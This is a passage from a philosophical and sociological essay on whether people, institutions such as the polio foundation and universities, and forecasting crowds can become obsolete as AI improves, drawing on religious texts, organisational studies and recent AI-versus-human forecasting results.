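The second step is the weakest. Carpenters have a task because other people want tables, and eyes have one because of what they do for the body, but it doesn't follow that human beings as such have a task. In *Meaning, Purpose, & Belonging*, a short essay in a philosophy department's newsletter, Fostervold accepts that knives are for cutting and teachers for teaching, but says the human race doesn't seem to be for anything. He thinks people acquire purposes by taking on roles they identify with, which doesn't include every role. For example, he found his former job selling electronics at Walmart meaningful only now and then.

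The third step has its own difficulty, because being distinctive doesn't make an activity good. Bernard Williams pointed out that one could as well pick out killing things for fun as the distinctively human activity. And if machines come to reason, people will share reasoning with them, just as they share perception with oxen. Aristotle's method of elimination, read strictly, would then leave human beings with nothing distinctive.

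Aristotle can't have meant it so strictly, because he thought that gods reason too. In the last book of the *Ethics*, he argues that contemplation is the best activity partly because it is what the gods do. He believed the gods reason far better than people, but he did not conclude that people should leave the reasoning to them.

At the start of the *Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes ends that are activities from ends that are products of an activity. A carpenter's work (*ergon*) produces a table, which a machine can make instead. But for Aristotle, the human good consists in a person's own activity. A machine might prove a theorem before any mathematician does, and so make her obsolete as a means of proving it, but it could not understand the proof for her. So whatever is wrong with Aristotle's argument, he arrives at a purpose that nobody else could fulfil in our place.

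### Purposes given by God

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from the Holy See's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, sets out the Catholic belief that God calls people to share in his life through knowledge and love, and to love one another. A machine could no more do this for someone than a neighbour could keep up that person's friendships. *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), the International Theological Commission's study of Christian ideas about human nature, makes a similar claim about being a person, which it describes as a gift that becomes "a non-transferable task" because each person has to shape their own identity.

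The dicasteries also believe that God gave people a unique role in cultivating and caring for the world, and this role looks more like a job. If machines came to manage forests and fisheries better than any government, a God who wanted only healthy forests would have reason to prefer the machines. But an all-powerful God could keep the forests healthy himself. If he gave people the task anyway, the point must lie at least partly in their doing it.

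The two dicasteries seem to agree. They write that people live out their likeness to God by tilling and keeping the earth, and they quote the medieval theologian Bonaventure, who held that God creates to show and share his glory rather than to increase it. People can accept help with this task. A farmer can use a machine to look after his land, but if he no longer knows or cares what happens there, he has given up the task, even if the land is thriving.

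People's place can also be less secure because God doesn't need them. According to the thirty-fifth chapter of the Quran, people need God, who needs nothing, and he could do away with them and bring about a new creation. On this view, usefulness was never why people had their place, so no one can secure it by being useful, and a machine couldn't take it by being more useful.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a pope's formal letter of teaching) about AI, Leo XIV (2026) declares that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed". He grants that AI systems often outdo people in speed and computation, so he can't mean surpassed in every ability. One of his arguments is that these systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, have no conscience, and don't understand what they produce. He also argues that human worth does not depend on ability or achievement, because God gives it to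 everyone he creates. He calls the idea that people must earn or justify their worth "particularly insidious".

The argument from worth is stronger because it doesn't depend on the limits of machines. Leo warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever feel. If one could, people would still have the worth he describes. A believer might conclude that God had called another kind of creature to share his life, but that would not make people obsolete, just as having a second child does not make the first obsolete.

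Leo also fears that treating the human being as something to surpass makes it easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy. The first doesn't strictly imply the second, since someone could hope for better successors and still respect every living person. But some history supports his warning about what people tend to do, including the example of the German doctors who recorded how much work each patient could do.

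When he presented the encyclical in May 2026, Leo called every person "unique and irreplaceable", as the US Conference of Catholic Bishops reports in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). In this sense, people can't replace one another either. When a priest dies, a new one can take over the parish, but the parishioners have still lost the priest they knew.

### Purposes in evolution and the cosmos

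Some writers find a purpose for humanity in nature instead. The astronomer Carl Sagan said in his television series *Cosmos* (1980) that "we are a way for the cosmos to know itself". The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that evolution was heading towards a final union of minds, which he called the Omega Point. Nietzsche's prophet in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* calls man a bridge and not a goal.

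Most of these purposes would make people easier to replace than Aristotle's or the Church's would. If humanity exists so that the universe contains knowledge of itself, it doesn't matter who has the knowledge. Machines that understood the stars better than astronomers do would serve that purpose better, and if they could also maintain themselves, people would be obsolete for it. If humanity is a bridge to something else, people would become obsolete even without a better replacement, because their purpose would be complete once the other side was reached. Teilhard's union is an exception, because he insisted that persons would keep their identities in it, and presumably nobody else could do that for them.

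There is little reason to believe in such purposes, however. Sagan's sentence is true if it means that people are part of the universe and know something about it. It doesn't follow that the universe wanted to be known, or that it was worse off before there were astronomers. Evolution doesn't head in one direction, either. The ancestors of tapeworms had guts, and the ancestors of blind cave fish could see. A lineage can lose a complicated organ when animals without it leave more young.

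This matters for talk of a "new evolutionary stage", which Leo attributes to the more radical posthumanists, who question whether human beings have a special place and imagine humans merging with machines. If machines replace people, they will have come later, as tapeworms came later than worms with guts, but that would not put them at a higher stage of evolution. Anyone who thinks the change would be an improvement has to say by what standard, and for whom.

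Even passing on genes isn't a purpose that people fail at by not having children. Natural selection helps explain why most people want sex and love their children, but it has no wishes, so a couple who use contraception aren't disobeying it.

### The paper-knife and the man in livery

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* distinguishes discovering a purpose that life already has from inventing one. Jean-Paul Sartre thought there was nothing to discover. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a lecture he gave in Paris in 1945, he contrasted a person with a paper-knife. Someone who makes a paper-knife knows what it is for before making it. People who believe in a creator think of him as a similar craftsman. Sartre did not believe in one, so he thought nobody had conceived of human beings in advance. They exist first, and then define themselves by what they do.

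A paper-knife becomes obsolete when people stop getting letters. On Sartre's view, a person could become obsolete only in a role, such as waiting tables. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), he described a café waiter whose movements are a little too quick and precise, as though being a waiter were his whole nature. If a conveyor belt replaced him, the waiter might well think he himself had become obsolete.

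But Sartre makes too much depend on whether people have a maker. In 2000 an American couple had a son, Adam Nash, after choosing an embryo whose tissue matched that of his six-year-old sister, who had an inherited disease likely to kill her. About a month after he was born, doctors gave her cells from his umbilical cord, and she recovered. Adam had served the purpose for which his parents had chosen that embryo, but nobody would call him obsolete. So a person can come into existence for a purpose without being *for* that purpose in the way a knife is for cutting.

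In a 1957 lecture in Canberra, Kurt Baier argued that giving a person a purpose is wrong in itself, because "it is degrading for a man to be regarded as merely serving a purpose". A guest at a garden party who asks a man in livery what he is for insults him by putting him on a level with a gadget, a domestic animal or a slave, whose own aims count for little or nothing. Baier concluded that a perfectly good God could not assign people a purpose, because he would not degrade anyone. People who look to God's purpose for the meaning of life are therefore looking for something he couldn't give.

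Metz (2013), in *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, replies that Baier confuses using someone as a means with using him *merely* as a means. A customer who pays for a haircut uses the barber as a means without wronging him, while one who demands it at gunpoint treats him merely as a means. Similarly, God could make people for a purpose and then ask for their help without threats or deception, leaving them free to refuse.

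This seems right, and Adam Nash's parents are a human example, since they also wanted another child and loved him. But it defends only a God who makes requests. Many believers hold that God gives commands and punishes those who disobey, which is uncomfortably close to what the customer with the gun does. The barber also chose his trade before any customer came in, whereas nobody agrees to be created. Metz could answer that it only matters whether a person may refuse once she exists.

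The philosopher Sagid Salles developed Baier's objection in 2010, and Metz presents Salles's argument as a dilemma. If God gave everyone the same purpose, some people would have a better chance of achieving it through luck in their genes or upbringing, which would be unfair. If he tailored a purpose to each person, he would restrict their freedom. For example, someone whom God had made to be a human rights lawyer could not find as much meaning in working as a pianist.

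Metz thinks God could avoid both problems. He could give each person several purposes to choose from, so that the would-be lawyer might do as well as a philosopher or a trade union organiser. Or he could give everyone the same purpose and let the meaning of a person's life depend on how much of her possible progress she made. Someone who did 90 per cent of what she could would have a meaningful life even if a luckier person got further. More tentatively, Metz suggests that a single God-given purpose might be part of who a person is, in which case she couldn't complain about not being given another. That is harder to accept, because a woman who gives up law for the piano seems to be the same woman.

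Metz defends only the possibility of a respectful God, and he doesn't think a meaningful life requires a purpose from God. His reply also doesn't show that a purpose would keep people needed. A customer who has always treated his barber with respect may still buy clippers and stop coming, which makes the barber obsolete for cutting that customer's hair without degrading him. A slave, by contrast, may be badly needed despite being degraded.

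His idea about progress does give some protection against a more capable rival. If a person's life is meaningful because of how much she did of what she could, a machine that achieves more takes nothing away from her unless it finishes the task. If God had asked people to rid the world of malaria and machines did it next year, nobody could make any more progress. But believers usually name purposes that nobody can finish for somebody else, such as Metz's Christian example of loving God and one's neighbour.

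## Can an institution become obsolete?

Nobody else can finish loving our neighbours for us, but an institution may have a purpose that somebody can finish. Its founders usually write that purpose down, and sometimes it is achieved. So it seems we could tell whether an institution is obsolete by reading its charter and checking whether anyone still needs what the institution was founded to provide.

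But an institution can serve purposes other than the one in its charter. George Williams and other London drapers' assistants founded the Young Men's Christian Association in 1844 for prayer and Bible study. Many people now join to swim, and legislators who exempt it from tax expect it to benefit the public. It has also produced things nobody planned, such as basketball, which an instructor at its training school in Massachusetts invented in 1891. If all the praying stopped, the YMCA might be obsolete for its founders' purpose but still useful to the people who swim there.

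### Manifest and latent functions

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) supplied the usual terms for the gap between what people intend and what they bring about. The manifest functions of a practice are the intended consequences that help a person or group to adapt. Its latent functions also help, but the people involved neither intend nor recognise them.

Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a people of the American Southwest. Meteorologists agree that the ceremonies don't produce rain. Outsiders had often attributed them to superstition, but Merton thought this was name-calling and explained nothing. The ceremonies bring scattered members of the group together and let them express shared feelings, which may help explain why the ceremonies continue.

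If a group's rain ceremonies never made rain, they are useless for that purpose, not obsolete, because they never served it. But they could become obsolete for holding the group together if its members found a better way to do that, even though nobody had ever held a ceremony for that reason.

Latent functions are easy to claim, because almost any institution does somebody some good. Merton's definition helps a little by requiring the sociologist to specify who benefits. A new wage scheme, for example, may help a factory's owner and weaken the workers' union. Even then, the claim needs evidence. The sociologist David Sills was sceptical of many such claims about clubs and charities. In *Voluntary Associations* (1968), he pointed out that testing one properly would mean comparing similar places with and without the association, which researchers can seldom do.

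An institution's latent functions may also depend on its manifest ones. Merton quotes Thomas and Znaniecki's study of Polish peasants, who set up savings banks and theatres and got to know their neighbours through them. The two sociologists thought the shared pursuit was still the main reason for the association and its most lasting bond. If the villagers could borrow more cheaply elsewhere, their bank might close, and they would then lose a way of meeting their neighbours even though nobody had offered them a better one.

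### The polio foundation

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, which crippled thousands of Americans, mostly children. The foundation had 3,100 county chapters, and its March of Dimes campaigns collected small gifts from tens of millions of people. It paid for research and patients' care. In 1951 Jonas Salk, one of the scientists it funded, began developing a vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008), a history based on the foundation's archives, reports that its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself over lunch that year to the head of General Motors, saying "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". The vaccine proved safe and effective in 1955.

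Sills studied the foundation's local volunteers just before this success and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. He predicted that the foundation would survive because its volunteers had already turned it into "something other than a special purpose association". Ten years later the foundation was working on birth defects, and Sills considered his prediction confirmed.

Sociologists call this *goal succession*, in which an organisation takes up new goals when it has reached its old ones or events have made them irrelevant. They distinguish it from *goal displacement*, in which the means replace the end, as when union leaders put keeping their jobs ahead of their members' interests. The two can be hard to tell apart. Peter Blau, who described goal succession, thought organisations adopt new goals partly to justify their existence, which sounds much like displacement.

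The foundation's search for a new disease had something of both. According to an oral history by the health campaigner Mary Lasker, held by Columbia University, O'Connor told reporters in April 1955 that mental health was the country's greatest problem and that the foundation might take it up. But the criteria the foundation had been drawing up for its next programme favoured a disease that threatened everyone everywhere, because that would suit a campaign built on small gifts. Its leaders were choosing a problem to fit the organisation, and they rejected mental illness partly because they couldn't see what the volunteers would do about it.

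O'Connor argued that disbanding an organisation with so much talent and public support would be a "criminal disservice". He had a point, since a national network of volunteers takes years to build. Whether the network was worth keeping depended on whether the new work was needed and whether anyone else was doing it. Arthritis was among the diseases the foundation took up in 1958, but it already had its own charity, which resented the newcomer. O'Connor gave up the arthritis programme in 1964, when a strengthened Arthritis Foundation took over. Birth defects were a better choice, because other national agencies were neglecting them and families often hid affected children.

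Sills correctly predicted that the foundation would survive, but he made the change sound easier than it was. Annual gifts fell from more than $64 million in 1954 and did not return to that level until the 1980s, even without adjusting for inflation. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and more volunteers left than expected. Sills's study also had ties to the foundation's own planning. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review of *The Volunteers*, Columbia's Bureau of Applied Social Research and the American Institute of Public Opinion supported the study. The foundation had hired the same two organizations to find out whether it could change its mission.

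The foundation's work on polio was also unfinished, because a vaccine does nothing for someone the disease has already paralysed. In Toomey Gazette's *An Editorial* (1959), people whom the foundation had helped wrote that many of them still had to "plead for time" while they tried to become independent. O'Connor had promised to go on paying for polio patients' care, but he ended the payments in 1960 because there was no money. The foundation had not become obsolete for these patients, because they still needed the help it had stopped giving.

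Foundations devoted to developing a polio vaccine are obsolete in the United States. This one survived by changing its purpose, much as a human computer could survive the loss of her trade by becoming a programmer. It kept its president, many of its chapters and its fund-raising campaign. Whether the foundation escaped obsolescence or was replaced by a different institution is partly a choice of words, but the choice affects who can hold it to its promises. If it was the same institution, it still owed something to the patients, and it had a stronger claim than a new institution would have had to the loyalty of people who had given their dimes to fight polio.

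An institution that has finished its job can also close without leaving anyone worse off. Unlike a person whose job is done, it has no life to lead apart from the lives of the people in it. But its staff and board may have reasons to keep it going. In another oral history held by Columbia University, the psychologist Kenneth Clark recalled thinking that a child labour organisation no longer needed whatever influence it had. He said it is extremely difficult for an agency to decide that it no longer has a function, even when the reason is success. He had found it hard to raise the subject with the staff and board of his own organisation.

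Sills compared the foundation with four other associations. He classed the YMCA and the American Red Cross as successful adapters and the Townsend Organization among the failures. The Townsend Organization had campaigned for national old-age pensions during the Depression. When prosperity returned, it turned to recreation for old people and to selling goods, and its membership fell sharply. Sills warned that four cases could not establish when associations manage to adapt. He also measured success by how well the organisation did, rather than by whether people still needed it.

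### How often government agencies die

If institutions usually closed once they stopped being useful, their survival would be good evidence that they were still useful. Americans often say that government agencies never close, whether or not they are useful. Kaufman (1976) tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* and found that only about 15 per cent of the federal agencies that existed in 1923 had gone by 1973.

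In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies created after 1945 and found that 251 had been terminated by the end of 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but the correct figure is 59 per cent, as reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Much of the difference comes from which agencies Kaufman and Lewis counted. Kaufman's method missed any agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, so it left out the shortest-lived ones. Many of the agencies he did count had already survived their early years, and Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of termination peaks about five years after an agency starts work. Lewis followed agencies from their start, so his data include those that ended early. He also included independent agencies, whereas Kaufman looked only inside the executive departments,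 where agencies may be safer.

Lewis makes the contrast look even greater by reporting Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or about 6 per cent. But the 421 seem to include agencies founded after 1923 that Kaufman selected because they still existed in 1973. Including them would lower the death rate, because they add to the total but not to the deaths.

The number of deaths also depends on how death is defined. Lewis counts an agency as dead if it disappears with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, even when its staff and some of its work carry on. In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and other transport, and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis says that the government rarely gives up an activity once it has the legal authority for it, so counting only the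 agencies whose work had stopped would give far fewer deaths. He counts an agency as new if it has a new name and different functions. By that rule, the polio foundation became a new organisation in 1958, when it shortened its name to the National Foundation and took on other diseases.

Neither count shows how many agencies were obsolete, because governments close useful agencies as well as useless ones. Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it began. An agency created by statute was about half as likely to end as one created by executive action. Under President Eisenhower, the agriculture secretary closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its functions elsewhere after its forecasts of cotton prices annoyed members of Congress.

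The Electric Home and Farm Authority is a better example of obsolescence. The government set it up in 1935 to help people buy electrical appliances in instalments. TIME's *U.S. at War* reported its end during the Second World War, when there were no more appliances to buy. Nothing was wrong with the agency, and people presumably still wanted refrigerators, but its loans were useless without any to buy.

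Private firms don't necessarily die faster than government bodies. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of how often organisations die, expecting the highest rates in the private sector, but found the highest average rates in the American federal government. Markets may be slower than people think to weed out firms that are no longer useful.

### Failing without closing

Some organisations survive for years while doing badly at what they are supposed to do. In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), Meyer and Zucker argue that such organisations are common, contrary to economists' long-held view that efficient organisations constantly replace inefficient ones. They explain this by separating an organisation's performance from its persistence. The owners of an unprofitable steel mill may want to close it, but the workers, suppliers and neighbours who depend on it want it to stay open, and they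 may have enough influence to get their way.

Failing is different from being obsolete. A fire brigade that always arrives late is failing, but the town still needs one. A factory that makes perfect typewriters may be obsolete because it can't sell them. A permanently failing mill may be obsolete for its owners' purpose but still useful to its workers, because it pays their wages. That alone doesn't justify keeping it open, because the money that covers its losses might support the workers better if given to them directly.

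Reputation can also keep an organisation going. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, John Meyer (not Marshall Meyer, Zucker's co-author) and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt structures society regards as proper, and that this helps them survive whether or not it makes their work more efficient. A hospital without a planning department might treat patients just as well, but its funders might suspect that something was wrong with it.

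### The university

The anthropologist Martin Mills describes strategic discussions at Britain's financially stretched universities in which people assume AI will inevitably replace much of what they do. He disagrees in *Replaced by bots?* (2025). Whether he is right depends on what a university is for. Universities have at least five purposes: teaching, certifying what students know, research, forming character, and providing a community.

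AI can already do some university teaching. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues had 194 Harvard physics students take one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a class designed to keep them actively involved. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. But their instructors had designed the tutor and given it worked solutions, and two lessons are a small part of a degree. The result suggests that AI can replace some lectures and classes more readily than it can replace the people who decide what to teach.

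Better teaching doesn't help if students avoid learning. Mills imagines a teacher using ChatGPT to set questions, students using it to answer them, and the teacher using it to mark the answers. They could finish assessing a whole course in minutes "without any education actually happening". Each step achieves its immediate aim, but the course was meant to change the students, and a machine can't undergo that change for them.

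The same trick damages certification. Employers use degrees to judge what graduates can do, but an essay written at home is no longer good evidence of that. Mills proposes reports showing how a student produced each document, and notes that supervised, handwritten examinations now look like the hardest system to cheat. AI could help to mark those examinations, and a testing company could run them, so employers might not need universities to certify skills. Certificates could also lose their use in the way the brewery's buildings did. If employers no longer wanted people who could draft contracts, even a perfectly accurate certificate of that skill would be of little use to them.

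AI can outdo people at some research tasks. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it learned from about 147,000 structures that scientists had already worked out. Mills argues more generally that AI depends on a steady supply of good human work and that models trained on other models' output get worse, so AI depends on academics more than they depend on it.

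Mills reported estimates that high-quality human data might run out as early as late 2026. AI systems have kept improving since he wrote, so a university would be unwise to count on their decline. His argument would give universities little security even if he were right about the data. He says that people are no more AI's rivals than wheat or dairy cattle are humanity's, but horses weren't farmers' rivals either, and farmers still stopped using them. A university that survived as a source of data would be serving an AI company's purpose, and the company could hire writers and scientists directly instead.

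Mills is more persuasive about character. He thinks universities have paid too much attention to qualifications and jobs, and too little to forming people who can think and write for themselves. He calls the idea that only what people produce matters a "corrosive philosophy". The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* similarly holds that teachers model human qualities for their students as well as conveying knowledge. An AI tutor might help a student become more independent, but it would not make her independence unnecessary. The university is more vulnerable to its human rivals, because people also form their characters in families, armies and first jobs, and some graduates leave university much as they arrived.

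A university's community is partly planned, through halls of residence and clubs, and partly a latent function. Students make lifelong friends, meet the people they marry, and provide income for the town's landlords. AI does not make a university less useful as a place to meet people. But most students come for a degree, as the Polish villagers came to their bank for loans. If the degree were worthless, some would still pay to spend three years among people their own age, but probably not enough to fill a university.

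AI could cause a university to close without being able to do everything the university does. Students and governments pay largely for teaching and certificates that lead to jobs, and this money supports much of the university's other work. Governments that needed fewer trained workers might well pay less. A philosophy seminar funded by business students' fees may have to close if that income falls, even if it is still the best way for twelve people to learn to argue. A university might also outlast its usefulness, because the law often requires doctors and lawyers to have degrees, and people respect old institutions.

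## Can a collective intelligence become obsolete?

A group has *collective intelligence* if its members can reach judgements or solve problems by combining their work. Unlike a university, a crowd of strangers has no legal privileges or established reputation to sustain it. The main reason to consult a crowd is that its members may know more together than any of them does alone.

At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh once a butcher had dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton studied 787 of the tickets and found that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds. The true weight was 1,198. Few visitors could have counted on getting so close by themselves, but their errors partly cancelled out when the guesses were combined. The butcher's scales were more accurate still, and a crowd's estimate is unnecessary once the ox can be weighed.

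Other groups do more than pool guesses. A market lets people act on knowledge that only others have. In Friedrich Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, one person describes a problem, another solves it, a third corrects the solution, and strangers read the result for years. An electorate judges the candidates for president and also chooses one, which no citizen can do alone.

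An AI that gave better answers would compete with a crowd much as the scales did, but it is less clear that it would compete with an electorate.

### Why a crowd beats its average member

Suppose the true value of something is 10, and two people estimate it as 8 and 14. Their errors are 2 and 4, so their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. But the average of their estimates is 11, and its squared error is only 1. The difference comes from their disagreement. Each estimate is 3 away from 11, so the variance of the estimates is 9, and 1 = 10 − 9. The same relation holds for any crowd:

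*crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates*

Each person's error is the sum of two differences, one between her estimate and the crowd's average and the other between that average and the truth. Her squared error is the sum of the squares of these differences plus twice their product. The products add up to zero across the crowd because differences from an average always do. So the average individual squared error equals the variance of the estimates plus the crowd's squared error.

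A crowd therefore never does worse than its average member, and does better whenever anybody disagrees. It can still do worse than its best member. If the estimates had been 11 and 14, the crowd's squared error would have been 6.25, while the person who said 11 would have had a squared error of 1. Anyone who knew beforehand that she was the better judge would have done better to ask only her. Crowds are useful largely because we seldom know beforehand who the best judge is, and an AI with a long public record of accurate answers could change that.

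AI can also make a crowd's average less accurate even as it makes each member more accurate. Suppose the people who said 8 and 14 first consult an AI that says 12, and each moves halfway towards it, to 10 and 13. Both are now closer to the true value of 10, and their average squared error falls from 10 to 4.5. But the variance of their answers falls by more, from 9 to 2.25, so the squared error of the crowd's average rises from 1 to 2.25. This won't always happen (an AI that said 10 would have helped the crowd too), but when everyone consults the same AI, their answers differ less and their errors cancel less.

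### When a weaker group still improves an AI's estimate

A group that is less accurate than an AI may still know something the AI doesn't. Let *a* be the spread (standard deviation) of the AI's errors, *h* the spread of the group's, and *r* the correlation between them, which is high if the two tend to go wrong together. Assume that neither errs more in one direction than the other. If the group gets weight *w* and the AI gets the rest, the variance of the blended estimate's error is

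(1 − *w*)²*a*² + *w*²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the best weight for the group:

*w* = (*a*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*)

The group deserves some weight only if the top of this fraction is positive, so *r* must be less than *a*/*h*. The worse the group is compared with the AI, the more independent its errors must be.

Suppose the group's errors are three times as large as the AI's, so *a* = 1 and *h* = 3. With a correlation of 0.2, the group's best weight is 0.4/8.8, or about 4.5 per cent, and using it lowers the variance by about 1.8 per cent. With no correlation, the weight and the reduction in variance would both be 10 per cent. At a correlation of one third, the group adds nothing. Above that, the best weight is negative, which means moving the AI's estimate away from the group's, but few people could know the correlation precisely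 enough to try this.

Even a useful group does harm if it is given too much weight. In the example with a correlation of 0.2, giving the group more than about 9 per cent of the weight makes the combined estimate worse than the AI's alone, and a plain average of the two has 2.8 times the AI's variance.

Hiring the group also costs money, so with the same accuracy it can be obsolete for a small decision and worth hiring for a large one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that a team of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Suppose a company's losses are proportional to the squared error, and it expects the AI's mistakes to cost it $10,000. An improvement of 1.8 per cent saves it about $180, which is less than the team's fee. If the expected loss is $10 million, the saving is about $180,000,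 which is enough to justify hiring the team.

Independence may be harder to keep than accuracy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements can be correlated because both rely on the same literature and data. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that many leading AI models also make highly correlated forecasts, and that the best teams combine models that are accurate but different from one another. By the same reasoning, a ward's nurses may be worth asking about a patient even if a machine is better at diagnosis, because they have seen things nobody wrote down. A panel of analysts may not be worth asking if they have read the same reports as the machine.

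### Forecasting crowds against AI

Forecasting is a good way to test this because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs a contest called ForecastBench, in which AI systems give probabilities for future events. Some questions come from data series, such as financial statistics, and others from prediction markets and similar websites. The AI systems compete against a group of superforecasters, whose median forecast is the human standard.

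In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this standard. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. These questions are a harder test of judgement because they often concern one-off events, while the other questions favour a machine that can look up a lot of data.

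"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal", though. The test for Cassi's system gave a p-value of 0.41, which means only that a gap like the one observed would be unsurprising if the two were equally accurate. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute compares their old answers with AI answers to later questions by adjusting for difficulty, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the contest's data, the superforecasters' market score is based on 57 resolved questions but counts as much as their score on 521 data questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster objects that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human mark by chance. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts.

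The forecasting website Metaculus makes a cleaner comparison, because its people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026 it set ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. On a scale where zero means that the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots then scored −0.26, a gap far too small to show that the professionals were better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

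Metaculus also runs an open tournament, the Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. The newsletter Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, says that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict contests. It also gives examples of how the machines do so well. For one question, Preseen's system followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. For another, it read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files, a task that used to be an obvious reason to consult a crowd, since somebody in it might read Amharic.

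Groups of language models have matched a human crowd at forecasting, but not a prediction market. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares the average forecast of a group of models with market prices, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. The models' score was about twice the market's. An earlier study found that a crowd of models did as well as a human crowd, but those people each answered once, without seeing the others' answers. Traders, by contrast, choose the questions they know about, watch the price and bet again when they learn something.

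*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* leaves open whether models that could react to one another would do better. In *ForecastGym* (2026), a test of four models, the market scored 0.176, better than the best single model's 0.217. Blending the models' forecasts with the market's did not help. A blend with 20 per cent of the weight on the models scored 0.179, and an equal blend scored 0.189. The models were less accurate than the market, and their errors apparently overlapped too much with the market's for a blend to improve on it. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), however, a blend of the market price and a specialised AI system, with about a third of the weight on the system, was more accurate than either alone on heavily traded markets.

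The best AI systems have roughly caught up with panels of expert forecasters, but it isn't clear that they have caught up with markets. This is partly because traders can use AI too. A trader whose AI finds a wrong price can profit by betting against it, and the bet moves the price towards the AI's estimate. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch gained 6 per cent in about three months by doing this with $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of Preseen, who sells an AI forecasting system, predicts that such systems will soon dominate these markets. If he is right, human traders may become obsolete while the market keeps working.

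The market itself would become obsolete only if nobody could improve on an AI forecast that everyone already had. Even then, it might still be useful for paying people to reveal what they know but haven't written down where a machine can read it. For example, an engineer may know that her company's new product will be late but never record it.

### People and machines working together

Adding a weaker judge often makes an answer worse, though it never has to, since the weaker judge can be given no weight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, usually with one person taking advice from a machine. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but worse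 than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

When people were better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination lost to it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the collection shows this pattern. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people only 55, and together they reached 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it don't. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

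Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments with generative AI, read them and extract the numbers. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but trailed whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. If a hospital learned from a study without that test that its doctors do better with AI, it still wouldn't know whether doctors using AI do better than the AI alone.

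The results vary widely between experiments, so an average can't reliably predict a particular case. Some of the losses may also come from how the experiments were designed. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't learn when to trust the AI. When people had both feedback and the AI's explanations, the combination scored about 0.3 above the better of the two alone, though the estimate is uncertain. With explanations but no feedback, it scored 0.31 below. No experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so the difference could have some other cause.

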